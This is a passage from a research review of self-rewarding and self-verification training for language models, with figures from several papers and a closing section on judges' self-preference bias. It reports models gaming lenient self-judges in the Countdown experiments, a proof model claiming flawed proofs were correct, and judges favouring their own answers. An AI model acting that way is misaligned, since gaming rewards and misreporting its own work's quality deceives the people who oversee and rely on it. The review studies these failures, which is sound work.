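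To reduce disagreement between a model's two judges, self-consistent internal rewards has both assess each pair of answers during training. A penalty pulls their predictions together whenever at least one of them is confident, and DPO uses only the pairs on which they agree. Another term rewards confident predictions, because the judges could otherwise agree by rating every pair 50–50. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rose from 22.1% to 35.0%.

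These gains are large, but Zhou and colleagues also used several grading prompts and a correction for length. The last round for Mistral-7B added 6.4 points, and removing either the length correction or the selection of agreed pairs reduced that gain by a little over two points. Agreement helps when the two judges make different mistakes, but it cannot catch an error that both make, such as accepting that a soft yolk takes twelve minutes.

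According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier method called CREAM discourages changes between rounds in the rewards implied by DPO, so that the preference data are more robust. A preference that flips from one round to the next is probably unreliable, but this method would not detect a bias that stays the same in every round.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of consistency to rankings. The model writes four answers to a question and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. Each answer's reward is its share of wins, adjusted to favour shorter winners. Each judgement gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. The model learns from both rewards through a version of GRPO, so its judging and answering change together throughout training.

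Their comparison is also a useful check on the older methods because it uses Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that was already much stronger than Llama 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Self-rewarding | 51.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.7% |
| SERL | 59.9% |

Self-rewarding brought no improvement in Ou and colleagues' comparison. To keep out outside information, they omitted the human-ranked judging examples that both older methods normally start with. This put the older methods at a disadvantage, but the result also suggests that self-rewarding depends on those examples.

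A single score for a whole mathematical solution doesn't show which step is wrong. If nine steps are sound and the tenth is wrong, training on the overall verdict makes all ten less likely. Process-based Self-Rewarding, a 2025 method, has the model compare pairs of individual steps and then trains it on the resulting preferences. Training can then target the faulty step, if the model can recognise it.

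Repeated training can also reduce the variety of answers. Song and colleagues' models, for example, settled on one solution to each problem. As a model does this, its samples become more alike and the judge has less to choose from. A consistent judge doesn't fix this and may make it worse by always favouring the same kind of answer. Adding new questions or rewarding different kinds of solution is more promising.

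### Mathematics and software

The early experiments mostly used open-ended requests, where it is hard to be certain that an answer improved. More recent work applies self-judging to problems with checkable answers, so that researchers can measure the judge's mistakes. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from self reward, or RLSR. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, solves problems, and a frozen copy marks each final answer as correct or incorrect without an answer key. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses these verdicts as rewards to train the model.

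One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 as (7 × 3) − 2. A program can check answers reliably, but the model judge was reliable only with careful instructions. The researchers tried four versions of these instructions. With the three less explicit versions, the answering model found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its true performance suffered. With the most explicit version, training on the model's own verdicts worked about as well as training on the program's, and both improved performance by roughly 20%. Finding those instructions took several attempts, and the researchers needed the program to tell which ones worked.

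Integrals also suit self-judging because a judge can check one by differentiating the answer, which is usually easier than integrating. On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The untrained model was right 54% of the time once the researchers allowed for formatting errors. By the earlier formula, about 91% of the answers the judge accepted would be right, which explains why the model could improve despite the judge's errors. But the share of wrong answers the judge accepted gradually rose during training.

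For a harder test, Simonds and colleagues had the model write 9,000 practice problems modelled on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The model then solved these problems and judged its own solutions. Its exam score rose by 8 points to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%, and then levelled off. The exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead means little, and practice on similar problems may not help with other integrals. The researchers blame the plateau on the frozen judge and propose updating it during training, but the results from Meta-Rewarding suggest that this would cause other problems.

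They also tried GPT-4o as the judge for a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model's score rose from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o scored only 42% on the same exam. This is good evidence that a judge can be useful on problems it often fails to solve, though here the model was not judging its own answers.

A model's verdicts can also add detail to a reward that is already reliable. When a software agent tries to fix a reported bug by editing a program, automated tests decide whether it succeeded. If every attempt at a task fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that task, even if one attempt found the right file and another searched in the wrong place. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the current version of the model compare attempts that had the same test result. They call this behavioral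 self-rewarding.

The judge compares two attempts using a summary of their actions, without the model's reasoning, and outputs which attempt was better and by how much. A program turns these comparisons into small bonuses and penalties. In the main experiments, only failed attempts received them, and none was larger than 0.15. Since a successful attempt earns 1, no failed attempt could earn more than a successful one, even if the judge was badly wrong.

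| Training of Qwen3-14B for 270 steps | Bugs fixed in one try | Bugs fixed in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Random bonuses for failed attempts | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Self-judging of successful attempts | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Self-judging of failed attempts | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| Self-judging of both | 33.1% | 44.6% |

These results are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. Comparing failed attempts helped most, which makes sense because the model otherwise learns nothing from them. A model with 32 billion parameters improved less, from 34.4% to 35.5%. Scores varied by about a point between repeated tests of the same model, so the evidence is stronger for the smaller model.

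Wu and colleagues gave the judge a correct fix for each bug but did not give it to the answering model, so the judging was not reference-free. The judge could recognise progress partly because it could compare the attempt with the correct fix.

### How much true labels add

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured what a model loses when it learns only from its own verdicts. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If A says "B and I are both knaves", A cannot be a knight, because the statement would then be false. So A is a knave, and since the statement is false, B must be a knight. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible solutions, but checking one only requires comparing it with each statement.

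The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. Each model judged its own solutions several times. A solution counted as right or wrong only if a large enough share of its verdicts agreed; otherwise it was left out. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on pairs of one solution judged right and one judged wrong. In a variant with revision, the model criticised a solution it had judged wrong and tried again, and each pair combined the old solution with a new one it judged right. For comparison, the researchers also trained the models on pairs with true labels.

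The last column shows the models' improvement from training on their own verdicts as a share of their improvement from training on true labels. The two-stage runs added training on puzzles with four or five people.

| Parameters and training | Before | Own verdicts | True labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
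| 4 billion, two stages | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| 12 billion, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| 12 billion, one round with revision | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Learning from their own verdicts helped the models considerably, except for the smallest one. The figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they come from the best of several thresholds for agreement between verdicts. With most of the other thresholds, the smallest model got worse and the 12-billion-parameter model gained 0 to 2.6 points. The comparison in the last row also puts the true labels at a slight disadvantage, because the run that used them did not include revision.

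Each additional round helped less. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.7% after one round of training on its own verdicts, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. When the third round used true labels instead, the score rose to 52.6%, so the model could still learn a lot from the same kind of puzzle, but its own verdicts had become the limit.

The order of training also mattered. In the two-stage runs, the model reached 53.3% whether it used true labels in both stages or its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and true labels on the harder ones. With true labels first and its own verdicts second, it reached at most 48.0%. If this holds elsewhere, developers could let a model judge its own work on easy problems and save their true labels for the difficult ones.

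The benefits were small outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 questions about mathematics and science, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but did not improve on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge failed to distinguish sound reasoning from plausible mistakes on these more open questions, but they could not confirm this without true labels.

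They also found that self-judged training made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but hardly changed how often they solved it at least once in 32 tries. This is better than the loss of variety that Song and colleagues saw, and it fits the sharpening account, in which a model becomes more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

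## Training one model to answer and to check its answers

In the experiments with knights and knaves, the model's own verdicts limited further improvement after a few rounds, although true labels could still improve its answers. Developers can also use true labels to improve the verdicts, by training one model both to write answers and to check them. The effects are easiest to measure in mathematics, where an answer key shows which verdicts are right.

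### A reward for checking alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models that never received a reward for solving a problem. The models earned rewards only for judging their own solutions correctly. Each training step worked like this:

1. The current model writes eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key and labels each solution right or wrong.
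3. The program discards solutions that are too long or have no single final answer. It also drops any problem that the model got wrong every time.
4. From the rest, it picks 128 solutions to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
5. The model judges these solutions without seeing the key, and GRPO rewards the verdicts that match the labels.

Because of the even split, the model can't earn most of the reward by giving every solution the same verdict.

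For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models for the same 1,000 steps in the usual way, with a reward for each right answer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and average solution length in tokens.

| Parameters | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to answer | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
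| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models that had only learned to check were about as accurate as the others, and the largest one used about a quarter of the tokens. One likely reason is that checking a solution without the answer key often means working through the problem, so the models were still practising mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models also learned to notice when their own reasoning was going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue the solutions. The model trained to check recovered more often than the untrained model or the one trained to answer.

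They explain the shorter solutions in the same way, saying that a model that checks well has less need for aimless rechecking. But reinforcement learning on right answers often makes solutions longer, while rewarding verdicts doesn't encourage this. So the difference may be partly because training on answers lengthens solutions, rather than because training on verdicts makes them more efficient.

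Matching the usual training also required little improvement, at least for the smallest model. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among its answers on four of the tests. On average, the vote was right 23.1% of the time before training, 23.4% after the usual training to answer, and 25.1% after training to check.

Learning to answer did little to improve the smallest model's ability to check its own solutions. The researchers also had all the models judge another model's solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

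| Parameters | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to check answers improves its answering, but that training it to answer does not improve its checking. Their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this conclusion well. At 7 billion parameters, however, training to answer improved the verdicts almost as much as training to check did. The asymmetry may therefore be limited to small models, and the researchers did not test any models above 7 billion parameters.

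### Learning both tasks together

Chen and colleagues then rewarded the same model for both answering and checking. Alternating between a phase of answering and a phase of checking gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to answer. Combining the two rewards in every step worked less well, and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 37.2%. Alternating takes extra computation, and for the 3-billion-parameter model it was no better than training only to check (29.5%).

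Both rewards in these experiments came from an answer key. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, extended joint training to requests that have no key. Their method mixes three kinds of task in a single GRPO run:

- The model solves mathematics and programming problems, and a program checks the answers.
- The model scores a list of answers from existing preference data. Its reward is Kendall's tau between its ranking and the known one, so with two answers it earns 1 for the right order and −1 for the wrong one.
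- The model writes eight answers to an open-ended request and then scores all eight itself. Those scores are the rewards.

Only the open-ended requests involve self-judging. The other tasks are there to keep the model's judgement tied to outside labels as training changes it. Lu and colleagues also left out the open-ended requests for the first 100 steps, so that the model had some training as a judge before it learned from its own scores.

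The URPO paper compares its method with the usual arrangement, in which a separate judge learns from the preference data and then stays frozen. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval and averaged 32.7% on mathematics when trained with the frozen judge, and 44.8 and 35.7% when trained with URPO. The advantage was smaller with Qwen3-8B, which scored 36.8 on AlpacaEval with the frozen judge and 39.3 with URPO, and did about equally well on mathematics with either. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B became unstable in training, so the researchers had to switch to a version with extra training in reasoning.

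Lu and colleagues also report that their model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.2% on RewardBench against 83.6%. The 85.2% comes from a different run, which left out the open-ended requests, so that model never trained on verdicts about its own answers. It scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The comparison therefore does not show that self-judging improved the judge, but it suggests that practice in mathematics makes a better judge than preference data alone, which is some evidence against a strict asymmetry between answering and checking.

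The run without preference data improved judging the least, scoring 62.4% on RewardBench compared with 57.2% for the untrained model. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs some human preference data before it can usefully reward itself. Self-rewarding brought no improvement in the SERL comparison, where Ou and colleagues had removed the human-ranked examples.

A model can also check its work as it writes. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters follows each step of a solution with a short critique and a verdict of right or wrong. It first learned the format from 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for a correct answer and, separately, for correctly judging whether its final answer was right. The reward for judging applied only to the tokens in the critiques, so that a good critique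 could not reinforce bad mathematics in the solution.

The model's accuracy on five tests rose from 41.2% to 48.4%, but it still judged its answers leniently. It accepted 90% of its right answers and rejected 43% of its wrong ones, compared with 96% and 21% without the reward for verdicts. By the gap formula, keeping only the answers it accepts would raise the share of right answers from 48% to about 59%, though more than half of the wrong answers would still pass. Xu and colleagues had no labels for the individual steps, and a verdict on the final answer gives little information about where a mistake occurred.

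### Learning to find the flaw

A model that can't find the mistake in a solution may find it easily when it is also given a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this to train a judge to write better feedback, without human critiques. The judge is given a problem and an attempted solution, and writes feedback and a verdict. Another copy of the same model is also given the reference solution. At each token of the judge's feedback, training moves the judge's probabilities towards those of the copy with the reference solution. A second reward, based on the answer key, favours correct verdicts.

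Suppose the attempt gives twelve minutes as the boiling time for an egg with a soft yolk. The judge writes "The main problem with this answer is" and would probably go on to criticize the layout. The informed copy can see a recipe with a boiling time of six to seven minutes, so it assigns a high probability to "the time" as the next words. After enough examples, the judge should check the boiling time without seeing a recipe. This can only work if the model already has some of the knowledge needed to spot the mistake.

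The judge has to learn from feedback it writes itself. When Wu and Raghunathan instead fine-tuned it on feedback from the informed copy, it did not improve. They suspect that the judge's own wording soon departs from the examples, which leads it into situations its training didn't cover. Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

The researchers tested the judge in a loop of up to 20 rounds. The answering model solved a problem, the judge accepted the solution or gave feedback, and the answering model revised its solution after each rejection. Both models were Qwen3-8B. They used problems on which the answering model usually failed, and divided them into "Hard" (solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 tries) and "Hardest" (never solved).

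The largest gain was on science questions in the Hardest group, where accuracy rose 14-fold, from 1.5% for a single answer without a judge to 21.0% for the answer at the end of the loop. With an untrained judge, the loop reached only 2.1%, so revision alone does not explain the gain. The ratio is so large mainly because the researchers chose questions that the model had always failed. In the Hard group, accuracy rose a little less than fourfold, from 11.5% to 42.4%.

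The gains in mathematics were smaller. On Hard problems, the loop reached 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the Hardest problems, it reached 5.5% with the trained judge, about twice its score with the untrained one. The judge can also be smaller than the answering model. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge, the loop reached 26.4% on the Hard problems.

Better feedback accounts for part of this. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the comments. Comments from an untrained judge raised accuracy on Hard problems by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong. Comments from the trained judge added another 3.2 points.

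### Training inside the revision loop

The 30% gain that Wu and Raghunathan report, by contrast, measures how much the answering model improved at its first attempt, with no judge present. They took a model that had stopped improving under the usual reinforcement learning and trained it inside the loop, with feedback from the frozen judge. The reward depended only on whether the final revision matched the answer key.

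On Hard problems, the accuracy of first attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, a relative gain of 30%. On the Hardest problems, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps brought no gain. The improvement in first attempts is surprising because the model could have kept writing poor ones and relied on the judge to correct them.

A further comparison shows how much the trained judge contributed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the two groups of problems together.

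| Training of the answering model | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with its own untrained feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| In the loop, with the trained judge | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The model's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of that improvement came from practising revision. The trained judge mattered more when the model then revised its answers during the test.

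Wu and Raghunathan also compared repeatedly revising an answer to writing several new ones and letting the judge choose among them. For the same number of attempts, revising worked better for the original model and for the one trained in the loop. It did not work better for the model with only ordinary reinforcement learning, which had never learned to use feedback. They take this as evidence that good feedback can do more than make a model more likely to give answers it already favours. That is plausible, but the judge had learned from reference solutions, so some of the new information came from outside the model.

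### Proofs that experts grade

A program can check a final answer by comparing it with a key, but it cannot check a proof written in ordinary language that way. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to judge proofs and used it to train a model to write them.

They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and refine proofs. Mathematical experts then graded a sample on a short scale:

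- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The judge sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists any flaws and predicts the expert's grade, for a reward of:

reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|

If the expert scored a proof 0, the judge gets a reward of 1 for predicting 0, 0.5 for predicting 0.5, and 0 for predicting 1. The reward is also 0 if the judge's output does not follow the required format.

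Like other judges trained on verdicts alone, this one could earn the full reward for a right grade with invented reasons. The remedy, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification, is to judge the judge's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses from 0 to 1 according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. A second judge learned to predict these grades, and its verdict then became part of the first judge's reward:

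reward = (1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|) × grade of the analysis

A correct grade now gets no reward if all the flaws cited to support it are invented. The meta-judge for chat answers had a similar role, but it was the same model with no training for that role, while this one was trained on expert grades.

After this training, the average grade of the judge's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The judge predicted the experts' grades of proofs no more accurately than before, so the improvement was in the reasons it gave for its grades. That improvement is uncertain, because the second judge graded the analyses, and the first had been trained to get high grades from it. Having experts grade the analyses would have provided better evidence.

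### A reward for admitting flaws

The answering model started as a copy of the trained judge, and at first its reward was the judge's grade for the proof. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

They therefore required a self-assessment after every proof, with a list of flaws and a grade, and changed the reward to:

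reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed grade − proof grade|) × grade of the self-assessment

The judge grades the proof, and meta-verification grades the self-assessment. The table shows the main cases, assuming that a self-assessment with the right grade also gives accurate reasons.

| Proof grade | Grade the model claims | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.24 |
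| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor flaw) | 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor flaw) | 1 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 × (0 to 1) | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 | 1.00 |

When a proof has a fatal flaw, the model gets a reward of 0.24 if it reports the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A sound proof gets at least 0.76 even with a worthless self-assessment, so the model gets less reward by deliberately writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws. It gets the most by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

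The extra term also lets the model learn from problems on which all its proofs are worthless, because attempts in which it admits failure score higher than those in which it claims success.

However, the reward measures honesty by agreement with the judge. Suppose the judge misses a fatal flaw in a proof and gives it a 1. The model earns 0.76 if it correctly grades its proof 0, but can earn 1.00 if it claims the proof is perfect. Training would then discourage the model from admitting the flaw, which is the behavior the reward is meant to produce.

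### Replacing the experts' grades

As the answering model's mistakes become subtler, a judge may miss them on a single reading, and experts take longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first sped up the grading by showing experts several of the judge's analyses of each proof. They then noticed that the experts were mainly confirming or rejecting reported flaws, which is the task that the second judge had learned. This led to an automatic procedure:

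1. The judge analyses each proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the program collects several meta-verification verdicts. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest grade. If enough of them are valid, that grade becomes the label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the label is 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

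A hypothetical example shows why both kinds of check are necessary. Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw in a proof, and a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound one. With 16 independent analyses, the chance of finding the real flaw at least once is 97%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Now suppose each reported flaw gets five further checks, each right 80% of the time, and a proof is marked down if a majority of those checks confirm at least one flaw. The procedure still catches 96% of flawed proofs, and it wrongly marks down only about 5% of sound ones.

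In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grades entirely. The judge therefore learned from labels that its earlier versions had produced, although experts had set the standard at the start. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but give no figures.

The calculation also depends on the analyses making independent mistakes. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, it will miss that flaw in all 16 attempts. The procedure then labels the flawed proof as perfect, and the next judge learns to accept such proofs.

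### Contest results

At the end of training, one model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used it in a large search. The search started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, 4,096 in all. In each round, a program selected the 64 best proofs and eight analyses of each, favoring analyses that reported flaws. The model then wrote a revised proof from each pair of proof and analysis. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

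| Contest | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for US and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

Mathematical experts graded the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the model's verdicts. But DeepSeek arranged the grading itself after the contests, and the scores are unofficial. The best human score on that Putnam was 90, though contestants work alone under a time limit and cannot compare hundreds of drafts.

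The checks seem to have been informative. Shao and colleagues report that proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, which would rarely happen if the model often raised false alarms. They also report that on most unsolved problems, the model found the real flaws in its proofs.

Other results in the paper rely more on DeepSeek's own judge. The judge rated the model's first attempts at 91 school-competition problems above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, but only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy that judge. In another test, the model wrote and repeatedly revised 32 proofs for each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 olympiad. The proof it rated highest was better than its average proof, which suggests that its self-assessments were useful, but this comparison also relied on DeepSeek's judge.

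The experiments also do not show which part of the method mattered most. Shao and colleagues do not compare answering models trained with and without the reward for self-assessment, or report how much meta-verification improved the proofs.

### Successors in 2026

DeepSeek published the trained model, which has 685 billion parameters, under a licence that allows free use (Willison, 2025). Repeating the training is much harder. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that DeepSeek did not release the training data or the reward functions, and that the method needs human judgement at several stages.

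Qu and colleagues' own model has only 4 billion parameters. They trained it first on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, and then with reinforcement learning. A separate model graded its proofs from 0 to 7, using a detailed rubric that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem. These rubrics replaced expert grades and meta-verification. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 57% when it could reason for up to two million tokens per problem. This shows that a small model can learn a good deal from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, but it doesn't test DeepSeek's way of training a judge.

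Other teams each borrowed one part of the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies DeepSeek's search to a model with 30 billion parameters. The search starts with 128 proofs, checks each one 64 times and runs for up to eight rounds. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter judge whose reward depends on how well its analysis agrees with an expert's. The judge reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight verdicts are favourable. Used this way, the judge was better than GPT-5.5 at detecting which held-out proofs were sound.

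Wu and Raghunathan had less success with meta-verification. When they tried it on Qwen3-8B as an alternative to their own method, it had little effect on how many problems the revision loop solved. They used GPT-5.2 to grade the judge's feedback because they had no access to DeepSeek's second judge. The problems were also different, so this was not a fair replication. But the result fits DeepSeek's finding that meta-verification improved the judge's reasons without making its grades more accurate.

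The closest successor so far is NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two specialised versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One learned from 414,890 synthetic examples, more than half of them assessments of proofs. The other learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward, but the researchers removed the part for self-assessment and gave the proof grade the full weight. This model still improved quickly, according to grades from GPT-5.5, so a reward for admitting flaws is not essential for learning to write proofs. The researchers do not report a comparison with that part included.

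In the contest system, the original model and both specialised versions wrote proofs, and the two specialised versions judged them. A proof passed only if it received full marks in all 16 verdicts. Moshkov and colleagues entered the system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Official graders gave its proofs 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. This result is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's results because the problems were new and the graders were independent of the developers.

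The official marks also showed that the system's own judges had been slightly too generous. They had estimated a total of about 32 points out of 42, but the system received 30, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The judges were too generous only on those two problems. A separate panel of models, which graded the proofs after the contest, made almost the same overestimate. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a blind spot that the models share. More verdicts from the same kinds of model would probably not have corrected it.

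## Biases of models that judge their own answers

Models that grade their own work can be too generous, like the judges in the olympiad system. Researchers can measure this bias before training on the verdicts.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers by others. It is hard to measure because a model that picks its own answer over another model's in 70 of 100 comparisons may be biased, or may have written the better answer in those 70.

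### Preference and merit

One way to measure a judge's bias is to compare its verdicts with a measure of quality from another source. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score that the judge gives its own answer, so a judge that gives itself 8 for an answer worth 7 has a bias of 1. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses mathematics, factual questions and programming, where an answer key or a test shows which answer is right. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is better and harmful if it is worse.

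*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here *a* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, *r* is how often the judge picks its own answer in those cases, and *u* is how often it picks its own answer when the other one is better. Suppose a judge wrote the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, and it picks its own answer in 54 of those 60 and in 20 of the other 40. It picks its own answer 74 times in total, 14 more than the 60 times that answer was better, so its bias is 0.14.

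If the judge had recognised only 40 of its 60 better answers, its overall bias would be zero, even though it would still have picked half of its worse answers. The overall bias can therefore hide harmful errors. But a judge that guesses will also pick half of its worse answers, so a high *u* shows favouritism only if the judge makes this mistake less often with other models' answers.

On questions with checkable answers, much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate because their own answers were better. Harmful self-preference was most common on questions the judge had answered badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to favour the ones they made. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

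### Recognising one's own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles. They then gave each model one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, and asked it which was better. In a separate test, they asked it which one it had written. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence across the two.

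The study had no human ratings of quality, but the models' choices contradicted one another. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the models must disagree about some pairs of summaries. Either at least one model is wrong about some of those pairs, or each model has standards that suit its own writing. Every pair of models showed this pattern.

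GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised theirs more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, showed the same trend. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2.

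This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation does not prove it. Fine-tuning a model to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it might also make the model pick that summary when asked which is better. That would not explain why a judge without this fine-tuning prefers its own writing.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

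In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for differences in answer quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by others. A choice counted as self-preference only if the model picked its own answer in both orders of presentation. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of equally good answers by other models, and the researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target. The bias is the rate at which the model picked its own answer minus the rate at which it picked the target. The table shows five of the models. Small discrepancies are due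 to rounding.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. A model with a bias near zero can still judge poorly. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, almost always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, and it was right only 51% of the time when one answer was much better. Even among the thirteen models that were right on at least 80% of these unequal pairs, ten had a bias of more than 8 points, six towards their own answers and four towards other models' answers.

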